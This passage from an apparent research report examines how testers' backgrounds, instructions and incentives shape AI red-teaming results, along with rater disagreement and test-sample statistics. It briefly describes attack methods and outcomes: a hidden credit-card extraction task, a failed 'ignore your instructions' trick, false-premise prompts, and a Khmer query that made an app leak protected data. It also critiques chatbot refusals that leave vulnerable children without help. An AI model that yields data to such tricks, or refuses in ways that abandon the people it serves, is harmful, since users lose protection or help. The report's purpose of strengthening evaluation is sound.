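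Users' complaints also leave out failures that users don't notice, and some users notice more than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots, found that skilled users ran into more failures than less skilled users. Skilled users checked answers and pushed back, which made failures visible and often allowed the users to recover from them. Less skilled users tended to accept the answers they got. Complaints may therefore come disproportionately from skilled users.

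### How much the instructions explain

If the gap arose mainly because testers and users are different kinds of people, the three red-teaming datasets should resemble one another more than they resemble users' complaints. They do so only slightly, if at all. By the same calculation, Anthropic's attacks overlap with STAR's by 41 percent and with DEF CON's by 37 percent, and STAR's overlap with DEF CON's by 34 percent. DEF CON's conversations are closer to the complaints than to either of the other two datasets.

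In some ways, STAR's testers were more like chatbot users than Anthropic's were. About 14 percent of STAR's red teamers and raters were aged 18 to 24, while Anthropic's survey found nobody that age. About a third reported anxiety and 16 percent depression. But STAR's overlap with users' complaints was only one point higher than Anthropic's. Its most common topics were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, which the instructions had told testers to attack.

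The DEF CON contest shows the effect of instructions even more clearly. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 set tasks. The task of extracting a hidden credit-card number attracted 13.5 percent of all conversations, and personal and financial data make up 12.7 percent of the DEF CON sample in STAR's comparison. The task of getting the model to make a mathematical mistake attracted 9.5 percent of conversations, and maths makes up 9.2 percent of the sample. Only one task asked directly for bad advice, and it concerned information security. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless describe the contest's instructions as relatively open-ended, and suggest that its testers drifted towards topics, such as the release of personal data, that nobody had set as key targets.

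Testers still had some influence within those limits, because the contest used a "jeopardy" format in which they picked tasks from a board. The credit-card task drew 2,350 conversations, while only 191 dealt with "overcorrection", where a model overcompensates for bias and treats a minority and a majority inconsistently. An even split would have given each task about 830. Contestants may have preferred the credit-card task because they could tell for certain whether they had obtained the number.

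Personal choice probably mattered most in Anthropic's study, where the instructions were more open-ended. Crime, help with malicious acts, explicit sexual content, and drugs and explosives together made up about 62 percent of the attacks, compared with 8.5 percent of users' complaints. People who are told to make a chatbot misbehave seem to think first of forbidden things. Users in the same age group as those workers might well have done the same if given the same task.

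Other differences also make a simple explanation difficult. The datasets come from different models and years, and the style of a model's replies may have affected how the software grouped the conversations. Unlike users of many assistants, STAR's testers could not upload documents, so they could not encounter some ordinary kinds of failure. Rewards also differed. Anthropic paid most of its workers by the set of conversations, STAR paid for time, and DEF CON gave its three winners graphics cards worth $4,500 each.

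A cleaner experiment would recruit two different groups, such as security specialists and ordinary users, and randomly give half of each group an open-ended task and the other half a list of targets, all with the same model and pay. None of these studies did this. Their evidence suggests that when instructions are specific, they largely determine the topic. Specific instructions are therefore an easy way to correct an omission, such as the lack of tests about everyday advice, but only if whoever writes them knows what is missing.

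### Experts and lay testers

People without technical training can supply some of that knowledge. At Pennsylvania State University's Bias-a-Thon in autumn 2023, students and staff competed to get biased answers from AI tools. It attracted 52 people and 75 valid entries. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025), the organisers retested the entries and interviewed nine entrants.

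Some entrants drew on their own lives and interests. One, who had a master's degree in religious studies, asked about religion, where they could tell if an answer left out one side of a story. Another suspected that training data contained little about gay people, asked for ten love stories and found that gay people were under-represented in them. The winning entry showed that models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable.

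Penn State's news release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, describes these as "a completely fresh set of biases". But the researchers' earlier paper, *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024), says that the biases the team could reproduce still concerned subjects in which researchers had been reporting bias for years, such as professions, crime and hiring. Both descriptions can be true if a few entries were original and most were not.

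The evidence does not fully support the headline claim that lay intuition works as well as expert technique. Guo and colleagues compared the entrants' strategies with those in the published literature on expert attacks, but they did not ask experts to compete on the same task. They reproduced 53 of the 66 entries they retested, by a generous standard. Entries that made a model choose between two options counted as reproduced if any of nine models favoured one option by more than 40 percentage points. The rest counted if any of the nine gave even one biased answer. The study does show that people without expertise in AI can find repeatable biases, but all the entrants belonged to a university, so it is weaker evidence about people who never went to one.

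The DEF CON contest drew a larger group of 2,244 people, including 220 students whom the organisers had flown in from 18 states. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued in a participant's account of the event that people from outside the technology industry better reflect how the tools will be used. This is plausible, but most participants had come to a hackers' convention, and the organisers' initial figures don't separate what the students found from what everyone else found.

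The methods that worked do support the argument, however. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*, the well-known trick of telling the model to ignore its instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Contestants did much better with questions that contained a false assumption, which the chatbot often accepted and elaborated on. Graders accepted 76 percent of submissions on faulty maths and 61 percent of those on made-up geography, but only 20 percent of those meant to get a model to excuse human-rights violations.

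An ordinary user can make a false assumption without meaning to. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers warn that innocent people may steer a model towards the answer they want just by mentioning their preferences and circumstances. The contest's models are now several generations old, so the success rates should not be read as current.

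Domain experts are unlikely to make such mistakes in their own field. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and classed 63.9 percent of users as novices in the subject they asked about and only 1.6 percent as experts. In 57.4 percent of conversations, the assistant's reply seemed meant for someone who knew more than the user. A cardiologist testing an assistant on heart disease will use the right terms and ask about the relevant symptoms. To trigger the failures that novices encounter, the cardiologist has to imitate a patient who does neither.

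Expertise does not necessarily make people more alert, either. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent is exposing them to a security risk, and only 8.6 percent noticed in the basic test. Professionals did worse than general users on tasks in their own field. In one comparison, 9.1 percent of professionals noticed the risk, compared with 13.5 percent of general users. The participants were using the agents for a task and had not been asked to look for failures, so the result may not apply to experts who are red teaming.

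Opening a contest to everyone does not guarantee a mix of people. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of programmes that pay people to find bias, looked at an open contest run by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. The winners worked in fields such as AI engineering, security engineering and quantum computing. The judges scored entries on how many violations the prompts produced and how varied they were, which may have favoured people used to working systematically.

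Professional red teaming can be narrower still. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that none of the 22 practitioners interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science to red-team a language model, though a few had done so on other projects, such as drug discovery with biologists. Most still studied single exchanges rather than conversations. The interviews do not represent the whole industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic bring in outside specialists.

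### Language and culture

Some failures are almost impossible to provoke without knowing a particular language or society. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised a test of cultural bias with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 and described it in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In Singapore, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and in one of eight regional languages. The experts were from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December, when Tamil was added.

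Before the test, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their countries. Indian participants chose caste, and South Koreans chose physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to work against the young, so a test for prejudice against old people would miss it. The organisers then added a category for biases specific to one country. There, graders accepted 77 percent of the answers that testers had flagged in regional languages, the highest rate of any category.

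Local knowledge also helped testers devise tests that outsiders would not have thought of. Thai testers gave a model a false, insulting definition of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often describes someone clever or experienced. In another test, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The request had not mentioned ethnicity. A tester who didn't know the local stereotypes would have had little reason to try this request and might have seen nothing wrong with the result.

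Across all categories, graders accepted 67.2 percent of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2 percent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, with Mandarin and Hindi as exceptions. But people connected with IMDA graded the English answers, while a native speaker from each country graded the others, so part of the gap may come from the graders. Testers may also have been more inventive in their own language. The percentages cover only answers that testers chose to flag, so they don't measure how often the models failed.

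Graders accepted about 60 percent of the answers each group flagged (1,335 of 2,209 for the experts and 1,887 of 3,104 for the online participants). This suggests that graders found the two groups' reports about equally convincing, but it doesn't show that the groups found the same kinds of bias or worked equally quickly. The experts had also helped define the categories of bias in advance, so their knowledge could have reached the online participants through the instructions. A developer might similarly be able to use a few people with local knowledge to direct a much larger pool of testers.

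Instructions and rewards also shaped the Singapore results. The organisers told testers to behave like ordinary users, so the biases they found are more relevant to everyday use than those from a hacking contest. Of the experts' accepted failures, 86.1 percent took a single prompt, but the scoring encouraged this. A success with one prompt earned three points and a success with three prompts earned only one, because the organisers wanted short examples for an automated test. Biases that emerge slowly over a long conversation therefore had little chance of appearing.

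IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026, but this time more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English. The same app released the data immediately in reply to a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and somebody who had already beaten the English version would have known what to look for. But an English-speaking tester could have spent another hour on the app without discovering how easily it failed in Khmer.

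## How testers' backgrounds affect what they recognise as a failure

A pool of testers can provoke a harmful answer and still miss it, because the answer becomes a finding only if someone marks it as harmful. Usually one or more raters read the conversation and compare the model's answers with a written rule. If they see nothing wrong, the developer counts the conversation as a success, and nobody builds a filter or a new test from it.

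### Who saw hate speech in STAR's conversations

In the STAR study, two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice in writing. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own verdict. When a conversation attacked a particular group, Weidinger and colleagues normally gave it to raters from that group (in-group raters). For comparison, they also gave some of these conversations to raters from outside it (out-group raters).

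In the paper's table, in-group raters marked 45 percent of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes as violations, and out-group raters marked 39 percent (p = 0.01). The paper's text gives the out-group share as 30 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the table's out-group figure of 41 percent for each of the two rules. Even 39 percent is slightly odd, because the combined share should lie between the shares for the two rules. The overall gap is probably only a few percentage points.

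The difference was significant only for hate speech, where in-group raters marked a violation in 50 percent of their ratings and out-group raters did so in 41 percent. For stereotypes, the shares were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37).

The written explanations suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. In-group raters more often objected when a conversation only alluded to their group, or when it contained a "positive" stereotype, which flatters a group but treats its members as all alike. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the user said something offensive and the model did not contradict it. They were also more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason an answer was acceptable. Out-group raters were therefore not simply more lenient, and a pool of only in-group raters might miss some of what out-group raters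 noticed.

Two features of the study weaken the comparison. Only 17 percent of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so most of the ratings compared are of different conversations. Matched raters also read in their instructions that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience. Reading this may have led some of them to flag more.

The raters scored 0.50 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from reading the rules differently, not from group membership. For instance, raters differed on whether a short story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. One rater accepted a statement that most Hispanic people are Roman Catholic because it was factually true. A clearer rule about fiction would have settled some of these cases, whoever was rating.

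### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Most labelling tasks use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings for each of 1,340 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe answers. For 990 of the conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For the other 350, they recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The 104 who remained after quality checks each rated all 350 conversations.

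The raters answered 16 to 24 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any of them made the overall rating "unsafe". In the set of 350, about 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the ratings that 252 people gave to the 1,340 conversations. A few severe raters or shocking conversations can raise a whole group's average, so the team used multilevel models. These give each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, then estimate how much age, gender, ethnicity and education add. The researchers also tested combinations of these characteristics, since the effect of being a woman, for example, may differ between ethnic groups.

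Age had the clearest effect. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe, and Homan and colleagues estimated a drop of about 35 percent with each step from Generation Z to millennials to older raters. Some sentences in their results, including the one that gives this figure, reverse the direction, but their tables and discussion both show that younger raters flag more. Women probably flagged slightly more than men. Their statistical model put the probability of a difference at 89 percent, but the probability of a large one at only 38 percent.

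Ethnicity mattered mostly in combination with other traits, such as gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to do so. Many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, and the statistical models did not include country, so differences between countries may explain part of the apparent effect of ethnicity.

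Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to the severity of a conversation. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. Those with no education beyond high school were estimated to be about three times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but the plausible range, from 0.8 to 15.7 times, is too wide to support any conclusion about the group.

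Professional background made a difference too. An in-house safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4 percent the reverse. The experts may have spotted dangers that the crowd overlooked. But they also write the guidelines for raters, and the questions covered matters such as endorsing a brand, which an expert in company policy would notice but an ordinary reader might not call unsafe.

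Quality checks can also affect whose judgements are kept. To find careless raters, Homan and colleagues looked for people who repeatedly gave the same answer, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with the others unusually often. They inspected the suspicious cases by hand and removed 31 people. The disagreement check is risky in a study of disagreement, because someone who consistently sees a harm that others miss will also disagree unusually often. A developer that applied this check automatically could remove the raters it had recruited for their different views.

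### How a majority vote can erase a group's judgement

Developers usually need one verdict per conversation, and a majority vote is the simplest way to get it. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 said "unsafe", 35 said "safe" and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters (16 of 23) said "unsafe", compared with 36 percent of White raters (9 of 25).

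A majority of this pool flagged the answer, but only a quarter of the pool was White. Suppose a developer's pool is instead 80 percent White and 20 percent Black, and both groups judge as they did here. The share of raters who say "unsafe" is then 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 70, or about 43 percent, which is less than half, so the developer records the answer as acceptable. If the raters split the same way on a hundred conversations, the developer will record all of them as acceptable, even though 70 percent of Black raters called each one unsafe.

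The table extends this calculation to other pools. The last column shows how often a panel of five drawn at random from each pool would flag the conversation by majority vote.

| Black raters in the pool (the rest White) | Share saying "unsafe" | Verdict of the whole pool | Chance that a panel of five flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | Acceptable | 25% |
| 20% | 43% | Acceptable | 37% |
| 50% | 53% | Unsafe | 56% |
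| 100% | 70% | Unsafe | 84% |

Black raters would have to make up more than 41 percent of such a pool to change the verdict, about three times their share of the US population. Even a pool that matched the public perfectly would therefore have passed this answer if everyone else had judged as the White raters did. Under majority rule, a small group can be outvoted every time even when its share of the raters matches its share of the population.

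A developer could count each group's votes separately and investigate any conversation that a majority of one group flags. This would have caught the lynching conversation, but it would also produce false alarms, because a group with only three or four raters will sometimes reach a majority by chance. Another option is arbitration, as in STAR. Its arbitrators read the reasons on both sides and usually weighed them instead of siding with one rater, so a lone objector with a good argument could prevail.

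Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it divides people sharply, so few others will show a gap of 34 points. It also doesn't follow their general pattern for age, since 67 percent of the oldest group called it unsafe, compared with 55 percent of the youngest. The average difference between groups is a poor predictor of how they will differ on a particular conversation.

### How little demographics explain

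Several studies have found that demographics are of very little help in predicting how a particular person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including DICES for safety, in which 2,614 people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings, giving it either the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education or just an ID number that linked the rater's answers.

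The rater's number worked much better, since it let the model learn from examples that rater 72, say, is severe. Adding demographic details to the number barely improved the results further. Demographics alone helped a little for raters who already appeared in the training data, but hardly at all for new ones. Most of that help came from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset, so a description such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" might simply have identified one rater, as the number did.

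Orlikowski and colleagues connect this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average. They also cite a 2023 study with the opposite result, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. They don't know why the two results differ. All their raters lived in the United States, so their data cannot show how much nationality matters.

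Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much demographics explain raters' disagreement about the same text. In three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7 percent. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Similarly, in the models of Homan and colleagues, who argue that demographics matter a great deal, accounting for demographics barely reduced the differences between individual raters.

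### Why a real difference can predict so badly

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting one person's verdict. Suppose, using STAR's figures for hate speech, that 50 percent of in-group raters and 41 percent of out-group raters mark a typical conversation as a violation, and that the two groups are equally large. Someone who doesn't know a rater's group does best by always guessing "no violation", which is right 54.5 percent of the time. Knowing the group doesn't improve this. "No violation" is right 59 percent of the time for out-group raters, and either guess is right half the time for in-group raters, so the average is still 54.5 percent. Group membership explains less than 1 percent of the variation in these verdicts.

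The same nine-point gap matters a great deal to a developer with many conversations to check. If each group rates 1,000 conversations, in-group raters will report about 500 violations and out-group raters about 410. With that many ratings, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points.

Wang and colleagues formalise this by treating a rating as the sum of three parts: what people in general think of the text, how the rater's group typically differs from that, and a remainder peculiar to the rater. In a single rating, the remainder is usually much larger than the group's part. Averaging *n* ratings divides the remainder's variance by *n*, so with 100 raters only a hundredth of it is left. The group's part does not shrink, because all the group's members share it.

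The researchers asked language models to predict ratings with and without the rater's demographic profile. The profile made almost no difference for individual ratings. The models scored 58.7 percent without it and at most 58.9 percent with it, where guessing would score 50. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared them with the average human rating, the profile cut the squared error by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

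The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. A developer cannot rely on one Black rater to represent Black users, since 30 percent of the Black raters in DICES did not call the lynching conversation unsafe. The group's view appears only when several of its members rate the same conversation. Homan and colleagues recommend having more people rate each conversation, even if each person then rates fewer. This should help most where the content concerns the group itself. Earlier research cited by Orlikowski and colleagues found the strongest effects in such cases, for example when LGBTQ people rated homophobic texts, and STAR found its clearest difference in hate speech. The raters' ethnicity probably matters very little for a conversation about tax returns.

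### What child-safety practitioners saw in answers that looked safe

Demographic categories are a rough substitute for experience, and developers can also ask testers about their experience directly. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with vulnerable children and teenagers, including five social workers, five educators, two psychologists and two therapists. Each participant looked at two or three of 12 invented messages from young people, along with two real chatbot answers to each message.

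Many of the answers the practitioners criticised contained nothing that a content rule would forbid. In one case, a 14-year-old asks what to buy her boyfriend for his 33rd birthday, and the chatbot suggests presents. A rater checking for sexual content, violence or insults would find none. The practitioners saw an adult who was probably abusing a child, and a chatbot that treated the relationship as normal. In another case, a young person mentions a bad grade and asks which bridges in New York are above a certain height. The bridge heights are harmless facts, but the practitioners read the question together with the bad grade as a possible sign of suicidal intent.

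They also found fault with advice that most adults would consider sensible. A chatbot told a hungry child to talk to a parent, but one practitioner pointed out that a parent's addiction may be the reason there is no food. Another answer directed the 14-year-old to a sexual-assault hotline. A practitioner doubted she would call, because she doesn't think of what is happening to her as assault. Others warned that a child may stop listening at the word "abuse", or may keep quiet after reading that school staff have to report what they hear. Several answers were too long, and one practitioner expected children to stop reading after the first paragraph.

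The practitioners preferred answers that asked questions before giving advice, described the danger in words a child would accept, and led the child to someone who could help. These judgements depend on knowing how children in trouble behave after reading an answer. A rater without that knowledge can check whether the answer mentions a hotline, but has little basis for predicting whether the child will call it.

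The social workers did not always agree. One thought it could be very dangerous to tell a particular child to speak to their mother, and another endorsed the same suggestion. One found it hard to object to information that a child could find with a search engine. Another noted that advice to tell one's parents about a pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities. A developer that hired only one social worker might mistake that person's opinion for the whole profession's.

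### When a refusal leaves a child worse off

Many safety tests count a refusal as a success. Cha and colleagues cite a test for classroom chatbots in which the chatbot should decline to answer a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. Under that rule, a rater has to mark a clear and accurate warning about alcohol as a failure, even if they think it is a good answer.

Three of the 12 cases paired a refusal with a fuller answer. The young people in them wanted to leave home secretly with a little brother, to take food from a shop because there was little at home, or to have a baby at 14. The first two can be read as requests for help with running away and stealing, but practitioners read them as signs that a child was in danger or hungry. A bare refusal addresses only the request, leaving the child with the same problem and one fewer place to seek help.

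One practitioner was more worried about what the child would learn from being turned away. A child who has always heard that nobody will help may have needed courage to ask, and a refusal confirms what they have heard. After that, they may not ask a teacher or a doctor either. Cha and colleagues support this concern with earlier research on what keeps young people from seeking help.

The practitioners objected strongly to the answer that listed bridges, and one thought that general chatbots should not handle such conversations at all. For the hungry child, one of them praised an answer that said taking food without paying is illegal and then suggested other ways to get food. A test that records only whether the model refused cannot distinguish that answer from instructions for shoplifting. Cha and colleagues therefore recommend judging whether an answer is likely to leave the young person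 better or worse off.

The study's evidence is expert predictions, since nobody followed real children to see what they did after a refusal. It also had no comparison group of ordinary raters, some of whom would surely have noticed the 33-year-old boyfriend, so it shows what practitioners can recognise but not how much they add to a normal pool of raters. The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed, so the interviews cannot show how often chatbots make these mistakes. None of the models is newer than the summer of 2025. No young people took part, partly because the need for parental consent tends to exclude those at greatest risk.

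The main analysis covered only single messages with single answers, which probably made the dangers easier to spot. For example, the bad grade and the bridges appeared in the same sentence. In a real conversation, a teenager might mention the grade on Monday and ask about bridges on Thursday. A rater of any profession who saw only Thursday's exchange would have no reason to flag it.

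## How many tests it takes to see a failure that affects few users

Testers may try the right thing and be able to recognise the failure, yet miss it because they ran too few tests. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so someone who has a hundred conversations with it will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand. A failure that affects only a small group of users is even harder to find, because most tests can't trigger it. A few standard formulas, most of them long used in medicine and survey research, show how many tests a developer needs and how much their division among groups matters.

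### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Let *t* be a group's share of the tests and *f* the share of that group's conversations in which the model fails. If the failure affects nobody else, a randomly chosen test reveals it with probability *tf* and misses it with probability 1 − *tf*. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next, the chance that all *n* of them miss is (1 − *tf*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reveals the failure is therefore

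1 − (1 − *tf*)ⁿ

Suppose a group makes up 0.1 percent of users, and a model fails in 5 percent of their conversations. If a developer runs 5,000 tests in proportion to users, about five will cover this group. Each of the 5,000 tests has a 1 in 20,000 chance of revealing the failure, so the developer has about a 22 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 60,000 tests, or 59 if all of them were done with that group.

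The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once.

| Failure rate within the group | All tests with the group | 10% of tests | 1% of tests | 0.1% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 149 | 1,497 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 | 5,990 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 300,000 |

These numbers are right only if raters recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and it takes 119 tests instead of 59. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains a similar correction that veterinary scientists make when they use an imperfect test to look for disease in a herd.

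The same formula underlies a well-known rule in website design. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) reported that one test user finds on average 31 percent of a site's usability problems, so five users find about 85 percent. The rule works because an average problem affects nearly a third of users. Five users would have only a 23 percent chance of finding a problem that affects one user in twenty. Nielsen also warned that the formula holds only for people who use a site in similar ways, and advised testing children and parents separately if both will use it. A later critique, *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, objected that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how much individuals differ in the problems they reveal. When the researchers re-examined some of their own data, they found that the formula predicted the number of problems well but could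 have been highly misleading about their frequency and severity.

### Giving each group its own tests

The developer with 5,000 tests could reserve 59 for the small group and divide the other 4,941 as before. Its chance of finding the failure would rise from 22 to 95 percent, and the other groups would lose only about 1 percent of their tests. Dividing tests in exact proportion to group size is a poor way to find failures, because it gives the fewest tests to the groups whose problems are hardest to see.

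Stratified testing avoids this by fixing the number of tests for each group in advance. With 5,000 tests, a developer could give 84 groups 59 tests each. If each group had its own failure that occurred in 5 percent of tests, the developer could expect to find about 80 of the 84 failures. It would miss about four by chance, so a group whose tests all pass may still have a failure.

Groups needn't get equal numbers of tests. Vets test more animals from groups where they expect more disease, which Stevenson calls risk-based sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It found that failures follow systematic patterns, so its method learns where they are likely and concentrates the tests there. The method could measure error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent to within about 1 percent of their value. Among models that all scored above 99.9 percent,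 failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

A developer can also stratify by the prompts it has already tried. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a way to choose which prompts to run again after each has had only a few runs, in order to find failures that the first round missed. This is useful when a model fails only occasionally on the same prompt, but it can't reveal failures on prompts the developer hasn't tried.

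### What a clean result rules out

When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is higher. This makes 3/*n* an approximate 95 percent upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

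Drug researchers rely on this rule because trials are often too small to show rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one sex or age group. *n* is then the number of tests in that subgroup. If 3,000 tests of an assistant reveal no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for the average user is 0.1 percent. If only 30 of those tests involved people over 65, the upper bound for them is about 10 percent.

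Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied these calculations to eight public sets of safety tests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a single failure. Its chance of passing the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, is still 12 percent. A clean result on 299 prompts is good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. If an old model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a new one fails on half a percent, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

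The rule of three also applies to the age survey in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in which none of the 115 respondents said they were 18 to 24. If the 115 were a random sample of a much larger workforce, people of that age would probably make up less than 3/115, or 2.6 percent, of it. The actual workforce had only 324 people, so the limit is slightly tighter, and probably no more than six of them were that young. If there had been seven, a random sample of 115 would have included at least one of them more than 95 percent of the time.

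Both calculations depend on a random sample, but the respondents chose to fill in the form, and two declined to give their age. There could therefore have been many more than six.

Even a perfect survey would put an upper limit only on the number of young testers, not on how often the model fails young users. The limit on that failure rate is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests with young users. If *n* is zero, 3/*n* is undefined and the failure rate could be anything up to 100 percent.

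### Correcting an average for missing or scarce groups

Leaving a group out of testing also distorts the estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose teenagers are 10 percent of an assistant's users, and the model fails in 20 percent of their conversations but only 2 percent of adults'. If every user has the same number of conversations, the true overall rate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 percent. Testing with only adults would give an estimate of about 2 percent. Adding more adults would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2 percent.

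If the pool includes some teenagers but not in proportion to their share of users, the developer can correct the average by reweighting. The developer calculates each group's failure rate, multiplies it by the group's share of users and adds the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also calculates a model's overall failure rate as a weighted sum, but its groups are kinds of prompts and answers instead of kinds of users.

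Reweighting becomes unreliable when a group has few tests. A group with user share *w*, failure rate *f* and *k* tests adds *w*²*f*(1 − *f*)/*k* to the variance of the overall estimate. With ten teenage tests, a single failure moves the estimate for all users by one percentage point. About one time in nine, the ten tests will include no failures, and the reweighted rate will be about 1.8 percent, which is further from the true rate than the figure from the all-adult pool.

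The table shows what happens when a developer divides 1,000 independent tests in different ways. "Typical error" means the standard error, the usual size of the error due to chance.

| Tests with teenagers | Expected average before reweighting | Typical error after reweighting | Typical error of the teenagers' own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
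| 10 | 2.2% | 1.3 points | 12.6 points |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 241 | 6.3% | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 11.0% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

Without tests by teenagers, the developer has no failure rate for them to multiply by 10 percent. The developer could use the adults' rate instead, but that would assume that teenagers and adults have the same experience.

The row with 241 tests gives the smallest error for the overall average. It follows Neyman allocation, a method from the 1930s that gives more tests to groups that are large or have more variable results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the method to AI evaluation, where the developer doesn't know in advance how variable each group's results will be. But the best way to divide tests for measuring an average can be a bad way to find failures. In the earlier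 example, a group makes up 0.1 percent of users and has a 5 percent failure rate. If the model fails everyone else 1 percent of the time, Neyman allocation would give the group only about 11 of 5,000 tests, because such a small group has little effect on the average. Those tests would have a 43 percent chance of revealing the failure.

Reweighting also can't produce an estimate for ordinary use from deliberately difficult cases, such as OpenAI's 2025 test conversations about mental health. Knowing how many users are in distress would not correct for this, because the test conversations are also more difficult than typical conversations with users in distress.

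### When a few people do most of the testing

All the calculations so far count independent tests, but one person's tests tend to resemble each other. A tester who has found a trick will probably use it again, as did the crowdworkers who reused a template for insults. The usual correction divides the number of tests by a "design effect":

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

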